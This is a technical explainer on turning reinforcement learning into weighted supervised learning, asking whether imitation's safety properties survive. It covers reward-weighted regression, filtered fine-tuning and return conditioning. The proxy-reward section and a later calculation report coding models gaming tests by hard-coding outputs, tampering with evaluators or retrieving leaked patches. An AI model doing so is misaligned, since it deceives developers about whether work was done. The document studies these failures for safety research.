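# Reducing reinforcement learning to supervised learning, and whether the safety properties carry over

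## What supervised learning offers that reinforcement learning does not

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and changes so that later attempts score higher. In supervised learning, the system repeatedly sees questions paired with the answers it should give, and adjusts until it reproduces those answers. Developers of language models use both, usually one after the other. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also built methods that combine the two. These methods collect behavior, score it, and then use ordinary supervised learning to train the system on either the high-scoring behavior or all of the behavior, labeled with its scores.

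Supervised learning is attractive partly because it is easier to run than reinforcement learning and partly because it may be safer. A system trained to raise a score may find ways of raising it that its designers never wanted. A system trained to copy people has no score to raise in this way. A method that copies high-scoring behavior has elements of both, and it isn't obvious which it more closely resembles in safety.

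### The vocabulary, on one example

In this example, a language model repairs software bugs, and automated tests check whether each repair worked. The model's *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible next step in each situation. The situation, or *state*, consists of the bug report, the files and everything the model has done so far. An *action* is one step, such as opening a file or editing a line, and a *trajectory* is one whole attempt, from the bug report to the finished patch. The *reward* is a score of 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The *return* is the total reward over the trajectory, which here equals the reward because the only reward comes at the end. For a chatbot, one prompt and one complete answer usually make up the whole trajectory, so "action" can mean an entire answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning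 from Human Feedback*).

*Behavior cloning* is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the actions in a dataset. For the bug-fixing model, an engineer would record human programmers at work and, for every recorded step, raise the probability that the network assigns to what the programmer did next. In symbols, the training minimizes

L = −Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π is the policy and the sum runs over the recorded pairs of state sᵢ and action aᵢ.

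*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model initially repairs a certain bug in one of two ways, each half the time, and after training picks the first way 90% of the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37 nats, while the divergence of the old from the new is 0.51. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty on the divergence of the new policy from the old, which grows large when the new policy favors answers that the old one almost never gave.

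### Two ways to train the same model

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, distinguish the two by the source of the data and the learner's goal. In supervised learning, the inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, each training input is paired with an output, and the goal is to minimize average error over that distribution. In reinforcement learning, there is no fixed distribution because the learner chooses what to try. They compare this to a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The walker can measure the signal at the present spot but can't tell from the reading where to go, so comparing two spots requires visiting both, including the worse one.

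Behavior cloning gives the bug-fixing model the next step the programmer actually took. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own patch and receives a 1 or a 0 from the tests, which doesn't indicate which line was wrong or what a good patch would have looked like. After the update, the model writes somewhat different patches, so the next batch of data comes from a different distribution.

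Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised learning task can easily be converted into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller errors as larger rewards. They hold that no general conversion exists in the opposite direction, because supervised learning tries to recover a function across a whole distribution, while reinforcement learning looks for the single input with the highest reward. This does not rule out intermediate methods. But supervised fitting does not maximize reward by itself, so if the finished policy scores higher than the people or programs it copied, another part of the method did the maximizing, most likely the choice of which data to copy.

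### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designers of the bug-fixing model want working software, but they can only measure whether tests pass. Passing tests is the *proxy reward*, working software is the *true reward*, and *reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward with a low true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists a simple example from programming, in which a model hard-codes the expected outputs instead of writing a general solution.

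Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, so nearly every useful proxy is hackable in principle. Determining whether a given training run will hack its proxy requires a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the true reward earned by a *base policy*, and defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than that. In the methods at issue, the base policy is the one that produced the data before any selection by reward.

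The problem is routine in current practice. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that copied fixes from a project's version history during training and evaluation. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that, for Alibaba's language models, 28.57% of attempts across three sets of software tasks counted as solved through some hack. That figure fell to 0.56% once the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the model's behavior.

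In an environment that the same team had already hardened, attempts that tampered with the evaluation machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that searched for an existing solution, such as the original patch, passed 72% of the time. Training on test results therefore pushes toward searching and away from tampering, for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Optimization pressure* is this push toward whatever behavior scores highest on the proxy, intended or not. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this pressure can lead to very bad outcomes even when the reward only rarely departs from the designers' real aims.

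### Four properties of plain imitation

The reduction is meant to keep four properties of supervised learning: training is stable, a low training loss means good performance, the policy stays near its data, and training creates no incentive to exploit errors in the reward. All four are easiest to defend for behavior cloning on a fixed dataset that humans produced.

Supervised learning is more stable because the examples and correct answers stay the same throughout training. A bad update raises the loss, and later updates repair it. In reinforcement learning, a bad update also spoils the next batch of data. Some reinforcement learning algorithms also compute their training targets from their own current estimates, and Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) note in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* that such methods can diverge. The gap in stability may have narrowed.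 Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, still list instability among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning on language models, along with reward engineering and compute-intensive sampling, but Lambert describes its loss functions in that setting as robust and scalable, and attributes the extra burden to infrastructure.

In supervised learning, the average loss on the training set estimates the average loss on new cases, provided the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. The estimate fails when the network overfits and memorizes noise or the quirks of a small sample. Barto and Dietterich cite a classical result that the number of examples needed to prevent this grows linearly with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of the model family's complexity. Reinforcement learning has no comparable measure that a learner can compute during training. Its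 natural loss is regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward obtained, and computing regret requires already knowing the best choice. Even imitation needs a more careful argument when a policy acts over many steps, though, because the policy's own mistakes can take it into states that the data never covered.

Behavior cloning keeps the policy near the data because its loss is, up to a constant, the KL divergence KL(demonstrations ‖ policy). In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) turned this idea into a theorem for an idealized imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help, and does so less often as it learns. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability under the imitator. This is a safety guarantee when the event is dangerous. Ordinary behavior cloning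 cannot ask for help, so the idea behind the theorem carries over to it better than the formal guarantee does.

A model can stay near the training data and still move far from what it was before training, and supervised learning often moves it further than reinforcement learning does. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a navigation task where the format of the directions changed between training and testing. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new format from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training cut it to 1.3%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many such comparisons mix differences in method with uneven data, small models and short training, so the claim that supervised learning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes is too strong. The forgetting of old skills is harder to attribute to these flaws. *Learning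 Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of classification, that forgetting can happen even if every demonstration is correct, because the network also fits the demonstrators' style.

Lambert also reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting closely tracks the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model (R² = 0.96). When they varied the possible causes one at a time, the whole difference in drift between supervised and reinforcement learning came from whether the training data was the model's own samples or an outside dataset. Reinforcement learning's downward push on bad answers made no discernible difference, so at least one supposed advantage of the algorithm came from its data.

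The last property, the missing incentive to exploit the reward, looks almost trivial for imitation, since the training contains no reward. If the human programmers never hunted for leaked solutions, a patch obtained that way is a poor prediction of what they would do, and the loss penalizes it even if it passes every test. Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend this reasoning to existential risk in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that however strong the optimization, its target is indistinguishability from humans, and a system that seized control of humanity would be a very bad imitation of a human. Most of their paper rebuts arguments that a goal-directed subroutine could form inside an imitator and take over its behavior, so the property is disputed even for pure imitation. It is also limited, because an imitator will reproduce whatever cheating its demonstrators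 did, at about the same rate.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states an objection to this approach: there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize past the ability of the people it imitates. Training a model to program better than the people in the dataset requires some judgment of quality, in the form of a score.

### Three methods, each with an inner fit and an outer loop

*Reward-weighted regression* is behavior cloning with each example weighted by its reward, or by a function of its reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the general procedure for a family of such algorithms, which is to weight the samples by some function of their return, then fit the policy to the sampled actions using those weights.

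*Return conditioning* keeps both good and bad attempts and trains the policy to predict each action given the return that followed. An operator then uses the policy by specifying a high return. The best-known example of this method is the decision transformer, a sequence model of the same kind as a language model.

*Expert iteration* produces behavior better than the policy's usual output, either by search or by drawing many samples and keeping the ones that score well. It then trains the policy to imitate that behavior and repeats the process with the improved policy.

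Underneath, the supervised step is nearly the same in all three. It minimizes

L = −Σ wᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ),

where wᵢ is a weight and gᵢ an optional label. Plain behavior cloning sets every weight to 1 and has no label. Reward-weighted regression puts a function of the reward into wᵢ, return conditioning puts the return into gᵢ, and expert iteration with filtered samples uses weights of 1 and 0 for what it keeps and what it throws away. This training on one fixed dataset, whether weighted, filtered or labeled, is the *inner fit*.

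The *outer loop* repeatedly collects data with the new policy, scores them, and fits again. Eysenbach and colleagues describe many reinforcement learning algorithms as alternating between finding good data and cloning them, and they justify this with a lower bound on expected reward. One crude version runs a noisy copy of the current policy and keeps the top 10% of what it collects. The inner fit is then ordinary supervised learning. But they note in a footnote that supervised learning may be less stable when iterated than on a fixed dataset, which suggests that its properties may not hold when the fit is repeated.

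A rough calculation from the Qwen Team's figures shows how imitating only passing attempts could increase hacking. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up 4.3% of the total and passed more often than the rest. If an engineer kept only the passing attempts and cloned them perfectly, the share of retrieval would rise to 5.2%. After ten such rounds, with pass rates unchanged, it would reach about 24%. Nobody ran that experiment, and real pass rates would shift along the way. But every round is plain imitation with no reward in the loss, so the pressure toward retrieval comes entirely from the choice of which attempts to imitate.

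Behavior cloning on human data uses neither the weights nor the loop, and the people who produced the data were not trying to pass the tests. The four properties credited to "supervised learning" could therefore come from either the loss function or the fixed human data, since the two are usually used together. Any that come from the loss function carry over to every method that uses it, but any that come from the human data disappear once a reward determines the training data.

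## How reward maximization becomes weighted imitation

An inequality connects reinforcement learning with behavior cloning. It lets an algorithm search for a high-scoring policy by repeatedly choosing data and then fitting a policy to that data with ordinary supervised learning.

### Splitting expected return into data and policy

Write π_θ(τ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ (the network's weights) produces the trajectory τ, and R(τ) for the return of that trajectory, which must not be negative. The expected return is

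J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) R(τ),

with the sum running over all possible trajectories. Whatever maximizes ln J(θ) also maximizes J(θ), so the derivation works with the logarithm. Take any second distribution q over the trajectories with a positive return, then multiply and divide by it:

ln J(θ) = ln Σ q(τ) · [ π_θ(τ) R(τ) / q(τ) ].

The sum is now an average under q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downward. Therefore

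ln J(θ) ≥ Σ q(τ) [ ln R(τ) + ln π_θ(τ) − ln q(τ) ] = F(θ, q).

In practice, q is the distribution of trajectories in the training data. Eysenbach and colleagues describe an alternating procedure, and each of its two steps raises the lower bound F.

With the policy fixed, F equals the average of ln R under q, minus KL(q ‖ π_θ). F is therefore larger when the data have high returns and stay close to what the policy already does. The q that maximizes F is q(τ) = π_θ(τ) R(τ) / J(θ), which weights each of the policy's own trajectories in proportion to its return. With this q, the inequality becomes an equality.

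With the data fixed, only ln π_θ(τ) depends on θ. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses, and θ has no effect on the responses. What remains to maximize is

Σ q(τ) Σ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the inner sum runs over the steps of the trajectory. This is behavior cloning on q. The term ln R(τ) has dropped out, so the reward affects the policy only through the choice of data.

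The expected return J cannot fall over one full turn. After the data step, F equals ln J for the old policy. The policy step cannot lower F, and ln J for the new policy is at least F. The argument assumes unlimited samples and a new policy that fits the weighted data at least as well as the old one did, so a network trained on a small batch can still get worse.

This alternation is called *expectation maximization*, a standard way to fit a model when some variables are unobserved. If R is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the best q is the probability distribution over the policy's trajectories, given that it succeeded. Fitting the policy to q then makes trajectories that tend to succeed more likely.

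### Reward-weighted regression

Putting the best q into practice gives reward-weighted regression. It starts from a policy and a reward function with no negative values.

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories with their returns.
2. Give each trajectory a weight wᵢ equal to its return, or to an increasing function of it.
3. Fit a new policy by minimizing −Σ wᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ).
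4. Make this the current policy and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner fit, and steps 1 and 4 make up the outer loop.

The idea goes back to a procedure Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1989 for problems with no sequence of states. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, mapped it onto expectation maximization and showed conditions under which it is guaranteed to increase the mean return, even when it changes the parameters a lot. Following a gradient has no such guarantee, because the gradient describes the objective only near the current parameters. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, generalized the framework to robot control, where trying randomly generated policies on a physical machine is infeasible. Their version handled only immediate rewards. Ashley,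 Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, credit two later groups with separately extending it to whole episodes.

Suppose the bug-fixing model has two ways of repairing a bug and picks each half the time. A grader always scores the first repair 0.9 and the second 0.3, so the mean score is 0.6. Among 100 attempts weighted by score, the 50 with the first repair have a total weight of 45, and the 50 with the second have 15. The policy that minimizes the weighted loss picks each repair in proportion to its total weight, so it picks the first one 75% of the time, and the mean score rises to 0.75. Each round triples the odds of the first repair, so a second round raises its share to 90% and the mean score to 0.84.

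The factor of three is the ratio of the two scores, so it depends on where the grader's scale starts. If the grader added 1 to every score, the same repair would still be better, but the ratio would fall to 1.9/1.3 and the first update would only reach 59%. An exponential weight avoids this, because adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. It also allows negative rewards.

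### Advantage weighting and the temperature β

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight each recorded action by exp(A/β), where the *advantage* A is the return that followed the action minus the average return from that state. Their algorithm runs two regressions in each round. One fits a value function V(s) that predicts the average return from each state, and the other fits the policy to the recorded actions using the exponential weights. Subtracting V(s) scales all the weights in a state equally, so it changes how much each state counts in the fit but not which action the ideal policy prefers there. Without the subtraction, states where every action earns a high return would dominate the fit. Peng and colleagues found it crucial to performance.

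The *temperature* β sets how sharply the weights favor the better actions. In the example, the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, and one update from equal shares gives these results:

| Weight | Share of first repair | Mean score | KL(new ‖ old), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 75% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| exp(A/β), β = 1 | 65% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| exp(A/β), β = 0.3 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| exp(A/β), β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 0.68 |

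A very large β amounts to plain behavior cloning. A very small one copies only the best action in the data.

The exponential comes from a constrained problem. Peng and colleagues maximize the expected improvement over the data policy μ, subject to a limit ε on the average KL divergence of the new policy from μ. The solution is

π*(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp(A/β),

where β is the multiplier on the constraint, in effect the price of each nat of divergence. An action that μ never takes has probability zero under π*, however good it might be. This looks like a built-in guarantee that the policy will stay near its data.

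The guarantee is weaker in the algorithm people actually run. Peng and colleagues hold β constant instead of adjusting it to meet a chosen ε, so nothing enforces a particular limit. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. They also cap the weights, because very large ones can make the gradients explode. μ is a mixture of the recent policies whose trajectories are still in the buffer, not the base policy, so it moves as the policy moves. The constraint limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the total distance after many rounds depends on the outer loop.

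### Fine-tuning on filtered data

Developers often fine-tune a language model on filtered answers without ever writing down a reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, treat the filter as the reward, worth 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that doesn't. Let π₀ be the base policy that produced the answers, and let u(τ) = π_θ(τ)/π₀(τ) be the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. If π₀ gives some probability to everything that π_θ can produce, then

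J(θ) = Σ π₀(τ) u(τ) R(τ).

For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u, with equality only at u = 1. Substituting this gives

J(θ) ≥ Σ π₀(τ) R(τ) [ 1 + ln π_θ(τ) − ln π₀(τ) ].

Only ln π_θ(τ) changes during training, and R keeps only the answers that passed. Up to constants, the right side is the average log-probability of those answers, which ordinary fine-tuning also maximizes. Qin and Springenberg present this connection as old, and their contribution is to apply it to fine-tuning large models.

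The bound is exact when training starts from the base policy, because every u is 1. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) concludes that any policy that improves the bound from there also improves the true objective. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the base policy. When training has doubled an answer's probability, u is 2 and 1 + ln u is 1.69. At a tenfold increase, u is 10 and 1 + ln u is 3.3. As an answer's probability goes to zero, 1 + ln u falls without limit.

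Qin and Springenberg show the effect with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the right lever always pays 1. A base policy that pulls each equally often earns 0.75 on average. Keeping only the pulls that paid leaves twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so a policy fitted to them pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. Always pulling right earns 1, but fine-tuning on this dataset never reaches that policy.

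Evaluating the bound shows why. At the fitted policy it is 0.79, close to the true value of 0.83. For a policy that pulls right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.64 and the true value is 0.95. For the best policy the bound is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data. The looseness of the bound therefore also keeps the fitted policy close to the data. If each weight came from one observed payoff, a small β would not help. However small β is, a successful left pull would have the same weight as a right pull, and the total weight on the right lever would never exceed twice that on the left.

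*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of stability. An objective that gives failures negative weights can increase without limit as their probabilities approach zero, and the model may break down as a result. Dropping the failures gives the objective an upper bound, but it also keeps the policy closer to the data, which limits how far the policy can improve before it needs fresh samples.

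### Importance weighting

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg apply the same inequality to the ratio π_θ/q, where q is a distribution they can choose. Each filtered answer then gets the weight q(τ)/π₀(τ), and the bound becomes exact as q approaches the current policy. In practice, q is a slightly outdated copy of the model, updated during training.

If training on the two-lever example fits the weighted data fully before each refresh, the share of right-lever pulls goes from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. Reward-weighted regression would reach the same shares by collecting new data in every round. Importance weighting thus has the same effect as the outer loop but uses a fixed dataset, so a developer can't assume that the policy will stay near the old data just because no new data is collected. In Qin and Springenberg's run, the policy ended up pulling only the right lever. They point out that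 it collapsed onto a single action, which happens to be the correct one here. The weights can also grow without bound on long answers, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them.

For their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from a Google model. They tested the fine-tuned model on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and hard science questions (GPQA Diamond).

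| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

The competition had only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three more correct answers. The theory also fits this experiment only loosely, because the weights depend on the probabilities of the policy that generated the data. That policy was a Google model whose parameters Qin and Springenberg could not access, so they substituted their own starting model.

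In their tests on simulated robots, the methods could learn from the true data policy's behavior and weight trajectories by graded returns. On mixed-quality data for a walking robot, fine-tuning on the top 10% of trajectories scored 58.8. Sampling the better trajectories more often raised the score to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. The best reinforcement learning baseline scored 81.8. On data from expert policies, the three supervised variants scored about the same. In a simulated kitchen with few good demonstrations, they scored 45.6, 58.2 and 61.8, in the same order.

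Other groups have found smaller gains or none. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhu, Su and colleagues report that the importance-weighted method scored 25.7% on code generation, against 26.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions, they report that it scored 33.0% in one comparison and 36.3% in another, while ordinary fine-tuning scored about 33.4% in both. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the importance-weighted method trained much like the paper's own method but performed worse in the end.

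### Ordinary fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The argument also runs in the other direction, starting from fine-tuning on demonstrations that nobody scored. A *policy gradient* method samples answers from the model and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the fine-tuning update in that form. For a question x with the demonstrated answer y*,

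∇ ln π(y* | x) = E over y ~ π of [ 1{y = y*} · (1/π(y | x)) · ∇ ln π(y | x) ].

The expression 1{y = y*} acts as a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. The factor 1/π is an importance weight that compensates for how rarely the model would produce that answer on its own. *GFT* (2026) calls this a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same relationship as replacing the model's own successes with the dataset's answer, which gets a fixed weight of 1 however unlikely the model was to succeed.

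Wu and colleagues consider the inverse-probability weight a defect because it lets improbable answers dominate the update. Their fix, *dynamic fine-tuning*, multiplies the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) by p, the model's current probability for that token. This changes the upward push on the token's raw score from 1 − p to p(1 − p), so a token with a probability of 1% gets a hundredth of the usual push.

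This change alters what training converges to. If 60% of programmers use one repair and 40% use another, ordinary fine-tuning approaches the same 60/40 split. Dynamic fine-tuning instead maximizes the average probability of matching a demonstration, which is highest when the model always uses the more common repair. The inverse-probability weight makes fine-tuning reproduce the demonstrators' frequencies, so removing it gives up one of the main attractions of imitation. Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Dynamic fine-tuning pushed token probabilities toward both extremes, and reinforcement learning methods did the same more mildly.

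Dynamic fine-tuning worked well where the model already had the relevant skill. A small mathematics model averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. On factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the method reinforcing the model's existing beliefs. The derivation can't fully explain the gains in mathematics, which came only from a token-level approximation. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer, as the derivation requires, gave an average of 15.8%, slightly below the untrained model.

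Zhu and colleagues treat dynamic fine-tuning as one choice of q in Qin and Springenberg's bound, where each filtered answer is weighted in proportion to its current probability. They state a theorem that this choice gives a strictly tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations. Their proof compares only the log-probability terms and omits the constants, which differ between the two choices. The theorem cannot hold for the full bounds, because the ordinary fine-tuning bound is exact when the policy equals the base policy.

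Their warning about drift has better support. Dynamic fine-tuning gives more weight to answers that are already probable, which makes them more probable and raises their weight again, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. In their medical experiments, dynamic fine-tuning moved the model far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, even though the dataset was fixed and contained no scores. *Anchored fine-tuning* adds a penalty on that divergence. With 10,000 medical examples, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.4% before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% after dynamic fine-tuning and 42.0% with the anchor. The anchor increased memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes.

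### What the equivalences leave open

A developer who repeatedly draws new samples from a model, keeps the successes and takes one fine-tuning step on them is doing reinforcement learning. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers N samples, of which K succeed and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0. The update of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, is then K/N times the update from fine-tuning on the successes alone, so for a single problem the two updates point in the same direction. Across problems the directions can differ if fine-tuning counts every problem equally, because REINFORCE gives less weight to problems that the model rarely solves. Any difference in safety between the two methods must come from taking many steps on the same batch, from older data or from data that someone else produced.

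The R in these formulas is whatever score the developer used. If the first repair in the example had earned its 0.9 by copying a leaked patch, the weights in the table would be the same. The guarantee that expected return does not fall therefore applies to this score, which is only a proxy for the true reward. How much repeated weighting lowers the true reward depends on how far the policy moves.

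The reverse reading, which treats supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, is less informative because it holds for any dataset, including careful demonstrations by people who never saw a score. The derivation multiplies and divides by the same probability, and the resulting reward is agreement with the demonstration. That reward is also not unique. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, and in that version every token has its own reward. If the same training run fits both a single reward for an exact match and a separate reward for every token, we cannot tell from the algebra what the trained model has learned to pursue, or whether it pursues anything.

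Equivalent objectives can also lead to different policies when data are limited. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) examines why training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning can beat fitting the policy directly to the same preference data. Swamy et al. find the most support for an explanation that applies to tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For these tasks, a simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Direct fitting searches a larger set of policies, so it needs more data.

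## Return-conditioned policies and the decision transformer

Reward-weighted regression gives a failed attempt little or no weight, so the new policy learns almost nothing from it. Return conditioning gives every attempt full weight and makes the score an input to the policy, which an operator can later set to any value.

### Labeling, training and asking

The method has three steps.

1. For each recorded step, add up the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. This sum, the *return-to-go*, becomes the step's label.
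2. Train the policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state and the label, which means minimizing −Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ).
3. To use the policy, choose a high target return and feed it in with the first state. After each action, subtract the reward received and feed in the remainder with the next state.

Suppose the bug-fixing model gets a list of ten bugs and one point for each repair. The operator asks for 8 points. After the model fixes three bugs, the target drops to 5, and the network predicts the action that came next in recorded attempts where five more repairs followed. The points already earned must be subtracted because the number in the input represented the reward still to come during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this procedure as closed-loop control because the policy responds at every step to the rewards and states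 that occurred.

An attempt that fixed only two of the ten bugs is still a correct example of how to fix two. The method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds on this observation and uses actions that led to a mediocre return as optimal supervision for a policy that is supposed to get a mediocre return. The label is always correct for the attempt because it comes from the rewards that followed. The method needs no expert demonstrations, and the network can learn from failed attempts whatever they share with successful ones, such as how to find the relevant file.

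### What the conditioned policy is

Let π₀(a | s) be the base policy, and let P(R | s, a) be the probability that an attempt ends up with return-to-go R if it takes action a in state s and then continues under the base policy. The probability of seeing both a and R can be written in two ways:

π₀(a | s) · P(R | s, a) = P(R | s) · π(a | s, R).

Dividing by P(R | s) gives Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, R) = π₀(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

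The denominator is the same for every action, so the conditioned policy is the base policy with each action's probability weighted by how likely that action makes the target return. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for continuous returns. A network matches this policy exactly only with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

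If the two repairs from before are each chosen half the time, and the tests now pass 90% of the time after the first and 30% after the second, then 60% of attempts pass overall. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 picks the first repair with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 75%. Conditioned on a return of 0, it picks the first repair with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 12.5%. One round of reward-weighted regression also reached 75%. With rewards of 0 and 1, cloning the successes and conditioning on success give the same ideal policy, so the two methods can differ only when returns take more than two values or when the network has to generalize from limited data.

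The formula also limits how much a requested return can change the policy. As with advantage weighting, an action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. Because P(R | s, a) is at most 1, no action can become more than 1/P(R | s) times as likely as it was. This limit is 1.67 for a return that 60% of attempts reach, and 1,000 for a return that one attempt in a thousand reaches. If no attempt reached the target from that state, the formula divides by zero, and the network's behavior depends on how it generalizes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that where outcomes depend heavily on chance, the formula also favors gambles that sometimes reach the target over actions with a better average return.

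Kumar and colleagues derive the method from nearly the same constrained problem as advantage weighting. For trajectories τ with return Z, and with p_μ for their distribution in the data, the solution is

p*(τ, Z) ∝ p_μ(τ, Z) exp(Z/β).

They split each side into the distribution of returns and the distribution of trajectories given a return:

p*(τ | Z) = p_μ(τ | Z) and p*(Z) ∝ p_μ(Z) exp(Z/β).

According to the first equation, the best way to get a particular return is to imitate how it was achieved in the data. The second equation shifts the requests toward high returns. All of the reward seeking is in this second equation, not in the supervised fit. Advantage-weighted regression uses the temperature β to fix the strength of the shift toward high returns before training. With return conditioning, an operator can increase it after training by requesting a larger return.

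### No value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function and then move the policy toward the actions with the highest predicted return. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) suggests that this second step causes much of these algorithms' trouble on fixed datasets, because optimizing a policy against a learned function can exploit the function's errors. Other methods for fixed datasets compensate by estimating values pessimistically or by penalizing departures from the data. The paper argues that return conditioning needs neither, because it trains on returns that occurred in the data and never optimizes against a learned value function. This explanation is a conjecture that the paper does not test separately.

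The conditioned policy still contains information about value. Dividing it by the base policy gives P(R | s, a)/P(R | s), so a well-trained network has implicitly learned which actions make a return more likely. Chen and colleagues also trained a variant to predict the return in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key early to benefit from reaching a door later. The predicted chance of success changed as those events happened. The training did not involve searching for actions that would raise the prediction.

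### The 2019 methods and their loop

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced the idea as *upside-down reinforcement learning*. The method takes a desired return as input and outputs an action, the reverse of an ordinary value function. The inputs are commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". Any two moments in a recorded trial define a command that the agent carried out between them, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples.

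Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) illustrate the time limit with a four-state toy problem in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points but leads to a state where the next step loses 1. The other action earns 1 point and ends the attempt. The command "get 1 point in one step" requires the second action, while "get 1 point in two steps" requires the first. They present the method as a way around Barto and Dietterich's view that there is no general way to convert reinforcement learning into supervised learning, but concede that it does not formally maximize expected return.

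Srivastava and colleagues achieved high returns by alternating supervised training with collecting new data. They started with random behavior. In each round, they kept only the best attempts so far, trained the network on them, and then commanded it to achieve returns between the average of the top attempts and one standard deviation above that average. They added the new attempts to the pool. Reward therefore affected the training data through both the attempts they kept and the returns they commanded.

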